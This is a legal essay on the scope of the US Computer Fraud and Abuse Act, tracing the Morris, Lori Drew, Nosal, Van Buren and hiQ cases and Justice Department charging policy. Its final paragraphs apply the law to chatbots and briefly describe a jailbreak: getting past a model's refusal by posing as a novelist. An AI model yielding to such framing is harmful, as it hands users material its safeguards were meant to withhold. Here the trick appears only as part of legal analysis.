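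The table shows how the changes would have affected Morris if he had known that the worm might well crash computers and released it anyway, and if he had honestly failed to see the danger. It lists the maximum prison terms for a first offender who damaged computers under (a)(5), assuming the losses were large enough.

| Law in force | State of mind about the damage | Reckless Morris | Careless Morris |
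|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 1994 | None required | Felony, 5 years | Felony, 5 years |
| 1994 to 1996 | Intent or recklessness | Misdemeanor, 1 year | No offence under (a)(5) |
| Since 1996 | Intent, recklessness or, for intruders, none | Felony, 5 years | Misdemeanor, 1 year |

Two later rounds of amendments mostly changed how much harm the government must prove. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* show that the 1996 law made a $5,000 loss, or one of a few other serious harms, part of the definition of "damage". A defendant could argue that intending damage meant intending a $5,000 loss. Congress undercut that argument in 2001 by moving those harms out of the definition. In 2008 it moved them again, into the rules on punishment, and added damage to ten or more computers to the list. Before 2008 the paragraph did not cover an intruder who did only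 minor damage, but since then he has been guilty of a misdemeanor.

### Morris under today's law

Prosecutors today would first consider (a)(5)(A), which carries up to ten years in prison where the damage causes a listed harm. Morris knowingly transmitted a program, and this offence does not require unauthorised access, so his authorised computer accounts would give him no defence. But the government would have to prove that he intended to cause damage, and the evidence suggests he did not, because he wanted the worm to run unnoticed and crashes exposed it.

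The charge under (A) would probably fail. A prosecutor might argue that "damage" includes any impairment of a system's integrity, and that Morris certainly meant to plant a hidden program on other people's machines. If hiding a program there is itself damage, he intended damage, and the crashes affect only the punishment. A jury might accept this argument, but it reads the statute too broadly, because almost every intruder who leaves something behind would then be guilty of the most serious grade, and Congress would have had little reason to create the other two.

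Paragraph (a)(5)(B) fits him much better. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and recklessly impaired data or a system. The password guessing would prove the access. His lawyers would argue that he was not reckless, because he had built in a check against duplicate copies and had misjudged the rate of reinfection. A man who believes he has dealt with a risk has not consciously disregarded it. The prosecutors would reply that he knew what accumulated copies do to a computer, and that he deliberately let one in seven duplicates through so that administrators could not easily kill the worm. He also had no way to recall it.

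The prosecutors have the stronger argument, though a jury could disagree. No court has found Morris reckless, because the 1986 offence did not require recklessness. The losses at a single laboratory would make the crime a felony, with a maximum sentence of five years, the same as he faced in 1990.

If the jury did disagree, (a)(5)(C) would remain, and he would have almost no defence to it. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *Damage to a Protected Computer Causing Loss*, jurors decide whether the defendant's access caused damage and loss, regardless of what he thought would happen. Congress kept this *Morris* rule on intent for intruders but cut the maximum sentence for a first offence from five years to one.

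### Punishing harm that nobody intended

The obvious criticism of that rule is that a person should not become a criminal, or a worse one, through a result he tried to avoid. The Supreme Court has since become more insistent on a guilty mind. In *Elonis v. US* (2015), it overturned the conviction of a man who had posted violent rap lyrics about his wife and others on Facebook. The law against threats named no mental state, and the trial judge had told the jurors to consider how a reasonable person would expect others to take the posts. The Court held that this was a test of negligence, and that "wrongdoing must be conscious to be criminal". The government had also argued, much as it had against Morris, that because Congress required an "intent to extort" in neighbouring offences, its silence about intent in this one was deliberate. The Court thought that this took the inference too far.

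In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a foreign student had fired guns after his university dismissed him for poor grades. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew he belonged to a group barred from having guns. It repeated that "knowingly" normally applies to every element listed after it, except those that merely bring a crime under federal law. If judges read the 1986 offence the same way today, Morris would have a better argument than he had in 1991. He could still lose, because the damage clause has its own verb and Congress had dropped the adverb that introduced the earlier version of that clause.

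The counterargument is that the Supreme Court applies the presumption to elements that "criminalize otherwise innocent conduct". Posting song lyrics and firing a gun at a range are lawful unless some further fact makes them criminal, so it matters a great deal whether the defendant knew that fact. Breaking into a computer is already wrongful. The Court said in *Elonis* that judges should add only as much of a mental state as is needed to separate wrongful conduct from innocent conduct, and for an intruder the word "intentionally" before "accesses" already does that. The Ninth Circuit took the same view in 1996, when it rejected Sablan's argument that the Constitution required proof of intent for every element. It held that the government had to prove "wrongful intent in accessing the computer" and that this was enough.

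This reply is enough to justify the conviction, and probably paragraph (C) too. It is a weaker justification for the severity of the punishment. Under the 1986 law, a first offender who entered a NASA computer without harming it faced at most one year in prison. If the computer crashed unexpectedly as a result, the maximum was five years, even though the offender's state of mind was the same. Congress removed that difference in 1996, when it made accidental damage a misdemeanor for a first offender.

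The reply also depends on the break-in being a real wrong, which is easy to accept when a man guesses passwords. But if "without authorization" also covered ignoring a condition in a website's small print, a person who did something most people would call innocent would be liable for a crash he could not have foreseen. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that "knowingly or intentionally", in the law on drug distribution, also applies to the words "except as authorized", so prosecutors must prove that a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorized. The CFAA is a different statute, but the same reasoning suggests that an intruder must know he lacks permission. The Senate committee of 1986 seems to have wanted that too, since it wrote of people with "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization". Such a rule would not help Morris, who guessed passwords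 and released the worm from MIT so that nobody would trace it to Cornell.

### What the case does not decide

*Morris* concerned one man's own actions. Morris wrote the worm, chose where to release it and started it himself, and it then spread without anyone else deciding to run it. He wanted it to enter as many computers as possible, including thousands he could not have named, so he intended the break-ins even though he did not intend the crashes. The judges did not have to consider a program that entered computers its author wanted it to leave alone.

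The court also did not have to consider an author who writes such a program but does not release it. Suppose Morris had posted the worm's code to a mailing list as a warning, and a stranger at another university had compiled and released it. The stranger would have made the unauthorized access, so the rule that intruders are liable for unintended damage would apply to the stranger. To convict Morris of helping, prosecutors would have to show that he meant the break-in to succeed. They might instead argue under today's (a)(5)(A) that he had "caused" the code's transmission by publishing it, but they would still have to prove that he intended the damage. *Morris* would not help them interpret "caused", because in 1988 Morris released the worm himself and the harm did not depend on anyone else's decision.

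## Why was Lori Drew prosecuted, and why did her conviction fall?

Morris broke into computers he had no permission to use, but Lori Drew's case involved a free website that anyone old enough could join. Nobody behind the false profile guessed a password or damaged a file. Los Angeles prosecutors argued that breaking the site's rules made these people intruders. A jury accepted part of that argument in November 2008, but the trial judge rejected it nine months later.

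### The "Josh Evans" profile

Drew lived in a suburb of St. Louis, Missouri, four doors away from 13-year-old Megan Meier. Megan had been friends with Drew's daughter Sarah, also 13, and the Drews suspected Megan of spreading rumors about Sarah. Around 20 September 2006, Ashley Grills, an 18-year-old who worked for Drew's coupon business, set up a MySpace account for a fictitious 16-year-old boy named Josh Evans. The profile showed a real boy's photograph without his permission. Over the next few weeks, "Josh" flirted with Megan.

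According to Fox News (2007), Megan's parents said that "Josh" messaged her on 15 October to say he no longer wanted to be her friend. On the 16th several people traded insults with Megan online, and in one of his last messages "Josh" told her that the world would be a better place without her. Megan, who had struggled with depression for years, tried to kill herself soon afterwards and died the next day. About six weeks later, her parents learned from another parent that Josh was not a real person.

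Witnesses disagreed about Drew's part in this. Grills testified in exchange for immunity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mother saw plan as clever, witness says*, she said that the profile was her own idea, but that Drew agreed to it and "thought it was funny". She also said that Drew was there when Grills accepted MySpace's terms, which neither of them read, and that Drew later helped word some of the messages. Drew's lawyer, Dean Steward, told the jury that Drew knew of the plan but neither encouraged it nor joined in, and that Grills was exaggerating Drew's role to protect herself.

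By her own account, Grills signed up to MySpace and sent most of the messages. Prosecutors therefore charged that Drew had "accessed and caused to be accessed" the site's computers, and added a conspiracy charge. The judge later referred to violations by Drew "and/or her co-conspirator" without separating the two. The case therefore did not settle when one person is liable for another's use of a website.

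### Why Missouri brought no charge

Jack Banas, the county prosecutor, announced on 3 December 2007 that he would not file charges. The Associated Press (2007) reported that he had reviewed the state's laws on stalking, harassment and child endangerment after federal authorities found no federal crime. Both harassment and stalking charges required proof that someone had sent a message to frighten, disturb or harass. Banas believed the group had created the profile to find out what Megan was saying about Sarah, and he regarded the cruel messages at the end as a heated argument.

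The state's laws also had gaps. The harassment statute did not mention the internet, and the stalking statute required repeated communications. Neither covered a parent who knowingly lets a child send hurtful messages from the family computer. Megan's town soon made internet harassment a crime, and Missouri later passed a law against cyberbullying, but new criminal laws cannot apply to earlier conduct.

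### How breaking a website's rules became a felony charge

Thomas O'Brien, the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, read about the case in the news. According to Glover's *Cyber-bully verdict is mixed* in the Los Angeles Times, lawyers in his office decided they could prosecute it there because MySpace had its headquarters in Beverly Hills. Every message between members also passed through the company's servers in Los Angeles County, so a message from the Drews to a girl four doors away travelled to California and back. In January 2008 a grand jury ordered MySpace to hand over evidence. Prosecutors were then considering fraud charges, with MySpace as the victim of the deception, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Federal Grand Jury v. MySpace* (2008). MySpace had not complained to the authorities.

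The grand jury indicted Drew on 15 May 2008 on one count of conspiracy and three counts of obtaining information by unauthorized access, each for a different date. Each count carried up to five years in prison. The argument had four steps:

1. MySpace authorized people to use its services only if they agreed to its terms. Those terms required truthful registration details. They also prohibited harassing other people, asking anyone under 18 for personal information, and posting a person's photograph without consent.
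2. Drew and the others deliberately broke those terms, so they used MySpace's computers without authorization or exceeded the authorization they had.
3. By doing so they obtained information about Megan from those computers. These three steps make up the misdemeanor in paragraph (a)(2)(C), with a maximum of one year.
4. They did it to further a tort, the intentional infliction of emotional distress, which means causing someone extreme distress by outrageous conduct, either intentionally or recklessly. This last step raised the maximum to five years.

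Orin Kerr, a law professor at George Washington University, had warned in a 2003 article that a prosecutor might try the second step. On the day of the indictment, he published three objections in *The MySpace Suicide Indictment*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He argued that a breach of contract should not count as unauthorized access, because almost everyone who uses the internet breaks some site's terms. The crime also required intent, and he saw no evidence that Drew had read the terms. Finally, she seemed to have wanted to hurt Megan rather than to obtain information.

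Another law professor, Daniel Solove, doubted the last objection, because news reports suggested that one of Drew's main reasons for the profile was to learn what Megan was saying. This purpose helped the prosecutors with the third step but hurt them with the fourth, because the more the group wanted information, the less likely it was that they had opened the account to cause distress.

In July 2008 Drew's lawyers asked the judge, George Wu, to dismiss the case. They argued that the indictment described no crime, that the statute was too vague, and that the government's theory let private companies decide what was criminal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, supported them with an amicus brief, a filing by someone outside the case. Two other public interest groups and 14 law teachers also signed it. EFF pointed out that Google's terms then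 required users to be old enough to make a contract, so under the government's theory every child who used its search engine was committing a crime. Wu rejected the vagueness argument at this stage. In the autumn Kerr joined the defence without pay and argued its main motion after the trial.

### The trial and the verdict

Wu let the jury hear about Megan's suicide but said he would instruct them that Drew was not charged with causing it. O'Brien gave the opening statement himself, and in closing he pointed at Drew and told jurors, "Folks, that's Josh Evans right there". The Los Angeles Times' *MySpace Trial Goes to Jury* reports that Steward asked Wu to throw out the charges after the prosecution finished, arguing that Drew could not have intentionally broken rules she had never read. Wu called this "a complicated legal issue" and let the jury decide first.

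On the three access counts, if the jurors were not all convinced that Drew had meant to further a tort, they could consider the lesser crime, which required only the first three steps. They returned their verdict on 26 November 2008.

| Count | Charge | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy (felony) | None; the jury deadlocked | Dismissed at the government's request |
| 2 to 4 | Unauthorized access to obtain information, to further the infliction of emotional distress (felony) | Not guilty on all three | Final |
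| 2 to 4, lesser crime | Unauthorized access to obtain information (misdemeanor) | Guilty on all three | Judge acquitted her in August 2009 |

The jury cleared Drew of the felonies but convicted her of three misdemeanors, which exposed her to three years in prison. The judge later cleared her of those too. People sometimes say that the jury cleared her entirely, and Glover's report opens with its decision to "acquit" her, although the next sentence gives the three convictions.

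The forewoman, Valentina Kunasz, told reporters that eight of the twelve jurors wanted to convict Drew of felony conspiracy, while the other four thought Drew had only wanted to learn what Megan was saying. She said the jury rejected the three other felonies because the messages on the dates charged were not especially malicious. The jurors could not count the final message, since Grills thought she had sent it through AOL's instant messenger rather than MySpace. This is one juror's account, and almost all the others declined to speak. If her account is accurate, the felony case failed largely because the cruelest message did not go through the MySpace computers on which the charges depended.

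### Terms of service can define authorization

Drew was never sentenced. On 2 July 2009, the day set for her sentencing, Wu announced that he intended to acquit her. His written decision for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *United States v. Drew* (2009), followed on 28 August. It begins with the statute, and Wu largely agreed with the prosecutors' reading of it.

Wu found that anyone who contacts a website and reads its response satisfies every element of the misdemeanor except the one about permission. The government had conceded that its only evidence that Drew lacked permission was the breach of MySpace's terms. If a breach could never make access unauthorized, Drew would have won without his reaching the constitutional question.

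Some scholars proposed to count access as unauthorized only when a person gets past a technical barrier such as a password. Wu thought this "might arguably be a preferable approach", but no court had adopted it and he found no support for it in the history of the Act. He gave "authorize" its dictionary meaning, to give permission. He reasoned that a website's owner may decide who uses it and on what conditions, and may announce those conditions in written terms. Most courts that had considered the matter, nearly all of them in civil suits, agreed. Grills had also ticked a box to accept MySpace's terms, although a new member could do that without opening the page that contained them. Wu concluded that an intentional breach of the terms could "potentially" be unauthorized access.

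Wu held that terms of service can set the limits of permission, but that the Constitution does not allow a criminal conviction to rest solely on a breach of them.

### Void for vagueness

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires criminal laws to be reasonably clear. The Supreme Court said in 1926 that a law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". A law fails this test when nobody can tell which fact makes the conduct a crime, but not merely because some cases are hard to decide or a fact is hard to prove. A requirement of intent can save a doubtful law, since a person who means to do wrong has less need of a warning.

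The doctrine ensures that people can find out what the law forbids, and it prevents police and prosecutors from choosing their own targets. The Supreme Court considers the second purpose more important. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people to show "credible and reliable" identification when police stopped them on the street, because each officer could decide what qualified. Wu found that the government's theory failed on both grounds, mainly the second.

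The judge listed four ways the statute failed to give notice. First, it never suggests that breaking a contract with a website is a crime. Ordinary people expect a breach of contract to lead to a lawsuit at most, especially when the service is free and they have not cheated anyone out of money.

Wu also found it unclear which breaches of MySpace's terms counted as crimes. MySpace prohibited gambling, chain letters, telling anyone your password and covering up the advertisements on your own page, but never specified which breaches would end a member's permission to use the site. A court could remove that doubt by treating every breach as a crime, but that would make the law far too broad.

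His third point was that the theory made the website's owner "the party who ultimately defines the criminal conduct". Owners often write vague terms. MySpace, for example, prohibited "unfair" content that drew visitors to certain profiles and reserved the right to decide what was prohibited. It could also change its terms by posting a notice, so a careful member would have had to reread them at every visit.

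The last defect came from contract law. Either side could demand that an arbitrator settle any dispute over the terms, so a criminal court might have to wait for an arbitrator's decision. Under California law, a breach does not automatically end a contract. MySpace could close the account of a member who broke the rules, but its terms did not say that permission ended automatically. The terms authorized people to use the site if they "agree to abide" by the rules, and someone who ticks the box and later breaks the rules has still agreed to them.

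This last point weakens the prosecution's case more than Wu recognized. If Drew's group had permission until MySpace withdrew it, their access was authorized, and the case fails under the statute without any constitutional argument. The point is also hard to reconcile with the first half of the opinion, where Wu found that the same terms could define authorization.

On enforcement, Wu objected to the "standardless sweep" of the government's theory, quoting *Kolender*. His examples of people who would break MySpace's rules included a lonely person who lies about age or height on a profile, a student who posts snapshots of classmates without asking, and a parent who messages the neighbors to sell a daughter's Girl Scout cookies. Megan had broken the rules too, because she was 13 and members had to be at least 14, but Wu wrote that "no one would seriously suggest" she was a criminal. MySpace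 eventually had more than 400 million profiles, and a company executive testified that there was no way to count how many broke the terms. If one in a hundred did, the theory would have made four million people liable to prosecution.

The paragraph gives prosecutors no basis for choosing among them. It does not require a complaint from the website, a financial loss or an invasion of privacy. The government replied that the word "intentionally" provided the limit, and cited *Sablan*, the Ninth Circuit's case about the former bank employee. Wu answered that *Sablan* concerned a different offence, a felony, and did not involve a public website or the vagueness doctrine. He added that if intent requires only a conscious breach, the requirement excludes almost nobody.

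Wu did not fully answer one objection to this part of the opinion. Outside free speech cases, a court should judge vagueness on the facts before it, and Drew's group was not a borderline case. No reader of MySpace's terms could think they allowed an adult's household to pose as a teenage boy, so it may seem odd to acquit Drew to protect people who sell cookies. The best answer is that it was unclear whether breaking the terms was a crime at all, and this affected Drew as much as anyone. Her case also showed the danger of unlimited discretion, because a prosecutor 1,500 miles away had picked out one false profile without any complaint from the site.

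### Why the felony was different

Wu had rejected the vagueness argument before the trial. In *Lori Drew Criminal Case Ends With a Whimper*, law professor Eric Goldman (2009) asked why, complaining that the later ruling did not depend on anything the jury found, so Wu could have spared everyone the trial.

Wu explained that Drew had faced a felony charge until the verdict. The felony requires access that furthers a crime or a tort, which normally involves some wrongful intent. He thought this extra requirement told people what to avoid and limited prosecutors. The case rested on the breach of terms alone only after the jury rejected the felony charge. This is a fair reply to Goldman about the felony, but Wu knew the jury might convict Drew of the misdemeanor instead, because he had given them that option.

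The extra requirement also does less than he suggested. It limits whom prosecutors can charge, but it does not tell users which breach ends their permission or prevent a website from rewriting its rules overnight. Three of Wu's four defects of notice would apply to the felony as well. Because the tort in Drew's indictment can be committed recklessly, prosecutors might have been able to prove the additional state of mind by showing only that she disregarded someone's feelings, in conduct that a court found outrageous. The opinion does not prevent a prosecutor from bringing the same felony charge again with better evidence.

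Wu also never decided whether a person can intentionally break terms she has not read. Grills said that she and Sarah had worried about getting into trouble, and that Drew had told them "people do it all the time". Her testimony suggests Drew knew the profile was improper, but it hardly proves that she knew MySpace forbade it, let alone that she knew she was using the company's computers without permission.

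### The case for the prosecution

Few specialists defended the charges in public. The most prominent was Nick Akerman, a lawyer who handled civil suits under the Act. In the San Jose Mercury News, Akerman (2008) argued that the critics relied on the false claims that Congress meant the law only for hackers and that the case would expose everyone who lies online to prosecution.

He had a good case on the first claim. The Act covers people who exceed the permission they have, as well as outsiders who break in. Businesses had already used the same wording to win lawsuits over breaches of website terms, and Wu agreed that it could cover Drew. The government gave up a stronger argument when it relied on the terms alone. MySpace kept the profiles of members under 16 private, and another member could read one only after the child accepted a request to become a "friend". If Megan had such a profile,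 the false identity got the group past a real barrier. The usual reply is that permission obtained by deception is still permission, though this is easier to accept when the lie concerns someone's motives than when it conceals who is asking.

Akerman's second claim is weaker. Prosecutors would be unlikely to pursue people who lie about their height, and even USA Today, which opposed the verdict, called the fear of such prosecutions absurd. But its editorial warned that a politically motivated prosecutor could exploit such a broad law. The vagueness doctrine exists so that citizens don't have to depend on a prosecutor's good sense. The jury had also convicted Drew of the version of the crime that doesn't require harm to anyone. Its forewoman told Wired that she always read the terms of service and that people too "lazy" to do so should be liable.

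After Wu's announcement, O'Brien defended the case to reporters, saying "It was a risk" and that his office would always take risks to protect children (eSchool News, 2009). Larry Downes (2009), a writer on technology law, called the charges "a cynical effort to appease an angry mob". Neither remark settles whether the legal theory was right. Megan's death explains why prosecutors wanted a charge, but the misdemeanor would have been the same if Josh Evans had been kind to her.

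### What the ruling left standing

Drew's own lawyers disagreed about what the decision did. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lori Drew Opinion Handed Down*, Kerr read it as an interpretation of the statute, under which unauthorized access, whatever it means, cannot mean a mere breach of terms. Steward thought Wu had in effect struck down part of the Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Dismissal of Web hoax charges finalized*. Kerr's account fits the decision better, because Wu wrote that the paragraph gives the police too much discretion and citizens too little notice if any conscious breach of terms is enough, and it remains in force for everything else.

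The difference matters most in civil suits. If "without authorization" does not cover a breach of terms, a company cannot sue over one under the Act, since the words mean the same in civil and criminal cases. If it does, and the Constitution only prevents the government from punishing the breach, the company can still sue. Goldman feared the second result. He welcomed the acquittal but called the first half of the opinion "gratuitous, meandering and confusing", and predicted that MySpace could cite that half if it ever sued Drew. He also objected to Wu's remark that people accept a site's terms merely by visiting it.

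No higher court resolved these doubts. CircleID (2009) reports that the U.S. Attorney's Office told the Ninth Circuit on 20 November 2009 that it would not appeal. The acquittal became final, and the government avoided the risk that an appeals court would make one trial judge's opinion binding across the western states.

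## Can breaking terms of service still be a federal crime?

After *Drew*, prosecutors elsewhere could still argue that breaking a website's rules makes a visitor's access unauthorized. The question came back mostly in cases about employees, because an office computer policy is much like a website's terms. In both, a private owner lets people use a computer and sets rules for using it. If breaking the office rules is a crime under the CFAA, breaking MySpace's rules would seem to be one too.

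### Office rules

David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a competitor. They logged in with their own passwords, downloaded names and contact details from a confidential database, and passed them to him, in violation of company policy. Prosecutors charged Nosal with aiding and abetting colleagues who had exceeded their authorized access in order to defraud the firm. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Nosal* (2012), nine of eleven judges held that these charges did not describe a crime. They read "exceeds authorized access" to cover violations of limits on access to information, but not of limits on its use. Nosal's colleagues had permission to open the database, so they had not exceeded their authorized access.

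The judges reasoned that Congress had passed the Act to stop hacking. The same phrase appears in paragraph (a)(2)(C), which requires no fraud, so the government's reading would have made it a crime to do sudoku online at work. The government promised not to prosecute trivial cases, but Chief Judge Alex Kozinski answered that citizens should not have to "live at the mercy of our local prosecutor". He cited Lori Drew's prosecution as an example of what prosecutors do when a tempting target appears.

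Judge Wu had reached a similar result on constitutional grounds. The Ninth Circuit interpreted the statute itself, so its ruling also limits civil suits.

The two dissenting judges objected that the case had nothing to do with people playing sudoku at work. Nosal's charge required an intent to defraud, which those people do not have, and the dissenters thought courts could deal with a silly prosecution if anyone ever brought one. They described Nosal's conduct fairly, but Congress wrote a single definition of "exceeds authorized access" for the whole section, so the court could not read the phrase more broadly in fraud cases than in others. Nosal was still convicted under the Act because his helpers, after leaving the firm, used a current employee's password to get back into its database. The Ninth Circuit upheld that conviction in 2016.

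The Second Circuit took the same side in *United States v. Valle* (2015). Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, had chatted online about kidnapping and eating women, and had looked up one woman in a police database without a police reason. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap and of exceeding authorized access. The trial judge threw out the conspiracy verdict, and the appeals court threw out the computer conviction. The appeals court found that the Act's text, history and purpose allowed both readings, so it applied the rule of lenity. It acknowledged that the legislative history partly supported the government, but wrote that in a criminal case "some support is not enough", in a passage reprinted in Techdirt's *Cannibal Cop Not Guilty Of 'Thought Crime'… And Didn't Violate The CFAA*.

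Five years earlier, the Eleventh Circuit had upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had done nearly the same thing, looking up former girlfriends and women he hoped to date.

### Aaron Swartz

By the time of *Valle*, the Act's breadth had become a public issue because of Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for free access to research. In late 2010 he began using MIT's network to download articles from JSTOR, a subscription archive of scholarly journals, and he eventually took more than four million. MIT let visitors use its network and JSTOR, but JSTOR's terms banned automated downloading. When JSTOR and MIT blocked his laptop, he changed the addresses that identified it. Later he connected it directly to the network in a wiring closet.

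Federal prosecutors in Boston charged Aaron Swartz in 2011, and by September 2012 they had raised the charges to 13 felonies, 11 of them under the CFAA. JSTOR had recovered its files and did not want a prosecution. Prosecutors offered him a plea deal with a few months in prison, which he refused. He killed himself in January 2013, aged 26, and prosecutors dropped the case.

No court therefore decided whether the charges were sound. Swartz's defenders compared him to Drew because JSTOR's terms were part of the case against him, but he had also got around blocks aimed at his computer. Orin Kerr, who had helped defend Drew, concluded within days that the charges were a fair reading of existing law, although he thought the law made it too easy for an offense to count as a felony.

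In June 2013 Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law. It would have removed "exceeds authorized access" from the Act and limited the crime to people who knowingly get around a technological or physical barrier to obtain information. It would also have stopped prosecutors from using the same conduct to multiply charges. The bill never left committee, and neither did a new version in 2015. It would have helped Drew, but it might not have saved Swartz, because a prosecutor could have argued that he got around a technological barrier by changing his network address.

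### Fake job applicants

Researchers also worried about the *Drew* theory. The academics in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) planned to test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender, which required giving the sites false information in breach of their terms, as Drew's group had done. Although nobody had charged them, they sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

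A Justice Department witness testified that the government could prosecute someone for breaking a site's terms even if the harm was minimal. Judge John Bates avoided the free speech question by holding that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. According to MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020), his two main reasons were that terms of service do not give people adequate notice of a crime and that treating a breach as criminal would let private companies write criminal law. Wu had made both points about MySpace, but Bates used them to interpret the statute. His ruling did not bind other judges, and website owners could still sue researchers for breach of contract.

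### Gates up or gates down

The Supreme Court settled the disagreement among the circuits the next year. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo reported him, and the FBI had Albo offer about $5,000 for a search of a police database, supposedly to find out whether a woman from a strip club was an undercover officer. Van Buren looked up her license plate using his own login, though he knew his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

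In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by a vote of six to three. The two sides disagreed about the word "so" in the statute's phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that it covered any clearly stated limit on the circumstances in which a person obtains information, including the purpose of a search. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that "so" refers to the method already mentioned in the sentence, obtaining information through a computer one is allowed to use. Congress had also deleted an earlier reference to "purposes" in 1986, which suggested that it no longer wanted purpose to matter.

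Barrett described the resulting test as "gates-up-or-down". A person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter a particular part of it. In a university's online gradebook, for example, a student may open her own marks, and a lecturer may open the marks of everyone in his class. If the student alters a web address to open a classmate's marks, she has entered a part of the system that is closed to her. If the lecturer looks up a student's marks out of spite, the university can dismiss him, but he has not violated the CFAA, because he has access to those marks and his motive is irrelevant.

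The majority added that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as embellishing an online dating profile. This point supported the Court's interpretation but was not necessary to it. The Court thought the text clear enough to decide the case without the rule of lenity.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride. He also showed that the majority's test can produce odd results. An employee whose company bars everyone from the games folder could commit a federal crime by playing solitaire, while a scientist with access to nuclear blueprints would not exceed that access by fetching them for an unfriendly country. The scientist example is less alarming because espionage laws would still apply. The solitaire example is a real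 problem, and whether it is a crime depends on whether a company policy alone, without a technical barrier, can put files off limits, which the majority did not decide.

Footnote 8 of *Van Buren v. United States* leaves open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized, or whether contracts and policies can too. Suppose a company keeps salary records in a folder with no password, and its policy forbids sales staff to open the folder for any reason. A salesman who opens it may be committing a crime if written rules count, but not if only technical barriers do. Breaking a rule that he may open the folder "for business purposes only" would still not be a crime under the Act, because he is allowed to open the folder and the rule limits only his reasons.

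EFF found the footnote odd because most of the opinion seemed to require defeating a technical limit, and Schneier, in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, thought the ruling had already answered the question. The next footnote supports them because it links authorization to passwords and credential checks. Written rules can arguably limit access too, since a "staff only" sign on an unlocked door tells people to keep out, and an owner with poor security has not invited everyone in. But if written rules count, the private parties who write them again decide what is criminal, which Barrett had criticized in the government's reading. An analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, concluded that after *Van Buren* the Act "does not make it a crime to break a promise online".

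Drew could not be convicted today on the theory her prosecutors used. MySpace let anyone register, and its rules about truthful profiles and harassment limited how members behaved after they joined. The question in footnote 8 is closer to a rule about who could join, such as MySpace's minimum age, which Megan Meier had not reached.

### Pages anyone can read

A dispute between hiQ Labs and the professional network LinkedIn tested how *Van Buren* applies to web pages that require no login. hiQ used automated programs to copy public LinkedIn profiles, and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop, citing the CFAA, and blocked its programs. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until trial. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*, and in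 April 2022 the appeals court upheld the injunction again.

The judges reasoned that a page open to the whole internet has no access barrier, so reading it is probably not access "without authorization" even after the owner has objected. Because the injunction was temporary, they decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about this issue. The ruling did not protect hiQ from contract law, and the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The companies ended the case in December 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

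### What the Justice Department promises

The courts had thus left some prosecutions possible, but the Justice Department ruled out some of these itself. In a 2014 policy, it told prosecutors only that charges over a breach of terms "may not be warranted". The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the section of its manual that replaced that policy in May 2022, bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. A paid service counts as open to the public if people can register without a human approving them. The Department also rejects the argument that a user's permission ends automatically when he breaks a rule. For example, it will not charge someone on that theory for using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them, which is close to what happened in Drew's case.

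However, if the owner sends an unambiguous written demand to stay away, and the person receives and understands it, prosecutors will treat later access as unauthorized under the policy. The policy's main rule and its commentary are in tension on the issue in footnote 8. The rule requires a division of the computer created by code or configuration, but the commentary makes a narrow exception for contracts that bar a person completely from certain files. The salesman who opened the salary folder could therefore argue that the policy protects him from prosecution, but he could not be sure of it.

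Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Swartz would not have qualified either, because he wanted the articles and was not testing anything, although SC Magazine's *DOJ won't prosecute good faith security researchers* calls him a security researcher.

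The policy still appears to be in force in late 2026. The manual included it unchanged in May, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted it as current on 2 October. As far as public reports show, President Trump's June 2026 order to prioritize AI-assisted intrusions did not replace it. The Department has archived the press release announcing the policy, but the policy itself remains in the manual. It does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue.

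### When misusing a chatbot is a crime

A person with a chatbot account has permission to send messages and read the replies. Suppose the provider's usage policy bans requests for malicious software, and he asks for some anyway. He still has permission to use the chatbot, and the ban only limits what he may ask for. The provider can close his account or sue him for breach of contract, but he has not violated the CFAA by asking. Using the software to attack somebody would be a crime.

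Suppose the chatbot refuses, and the user gets an answer by pretending to write a novel, a trick known as a jailbreak. A prosecutor could argue that he bypassed a technical barrier, the provider's safety training. The argument is weak because, under *Van Buren*, a gate blocks access to a computer or an area of one. The refusal does not verify the user's identity, and getting past it does not open a closed file. It only changes the reply the model writes to a customer who was already entitled to one.

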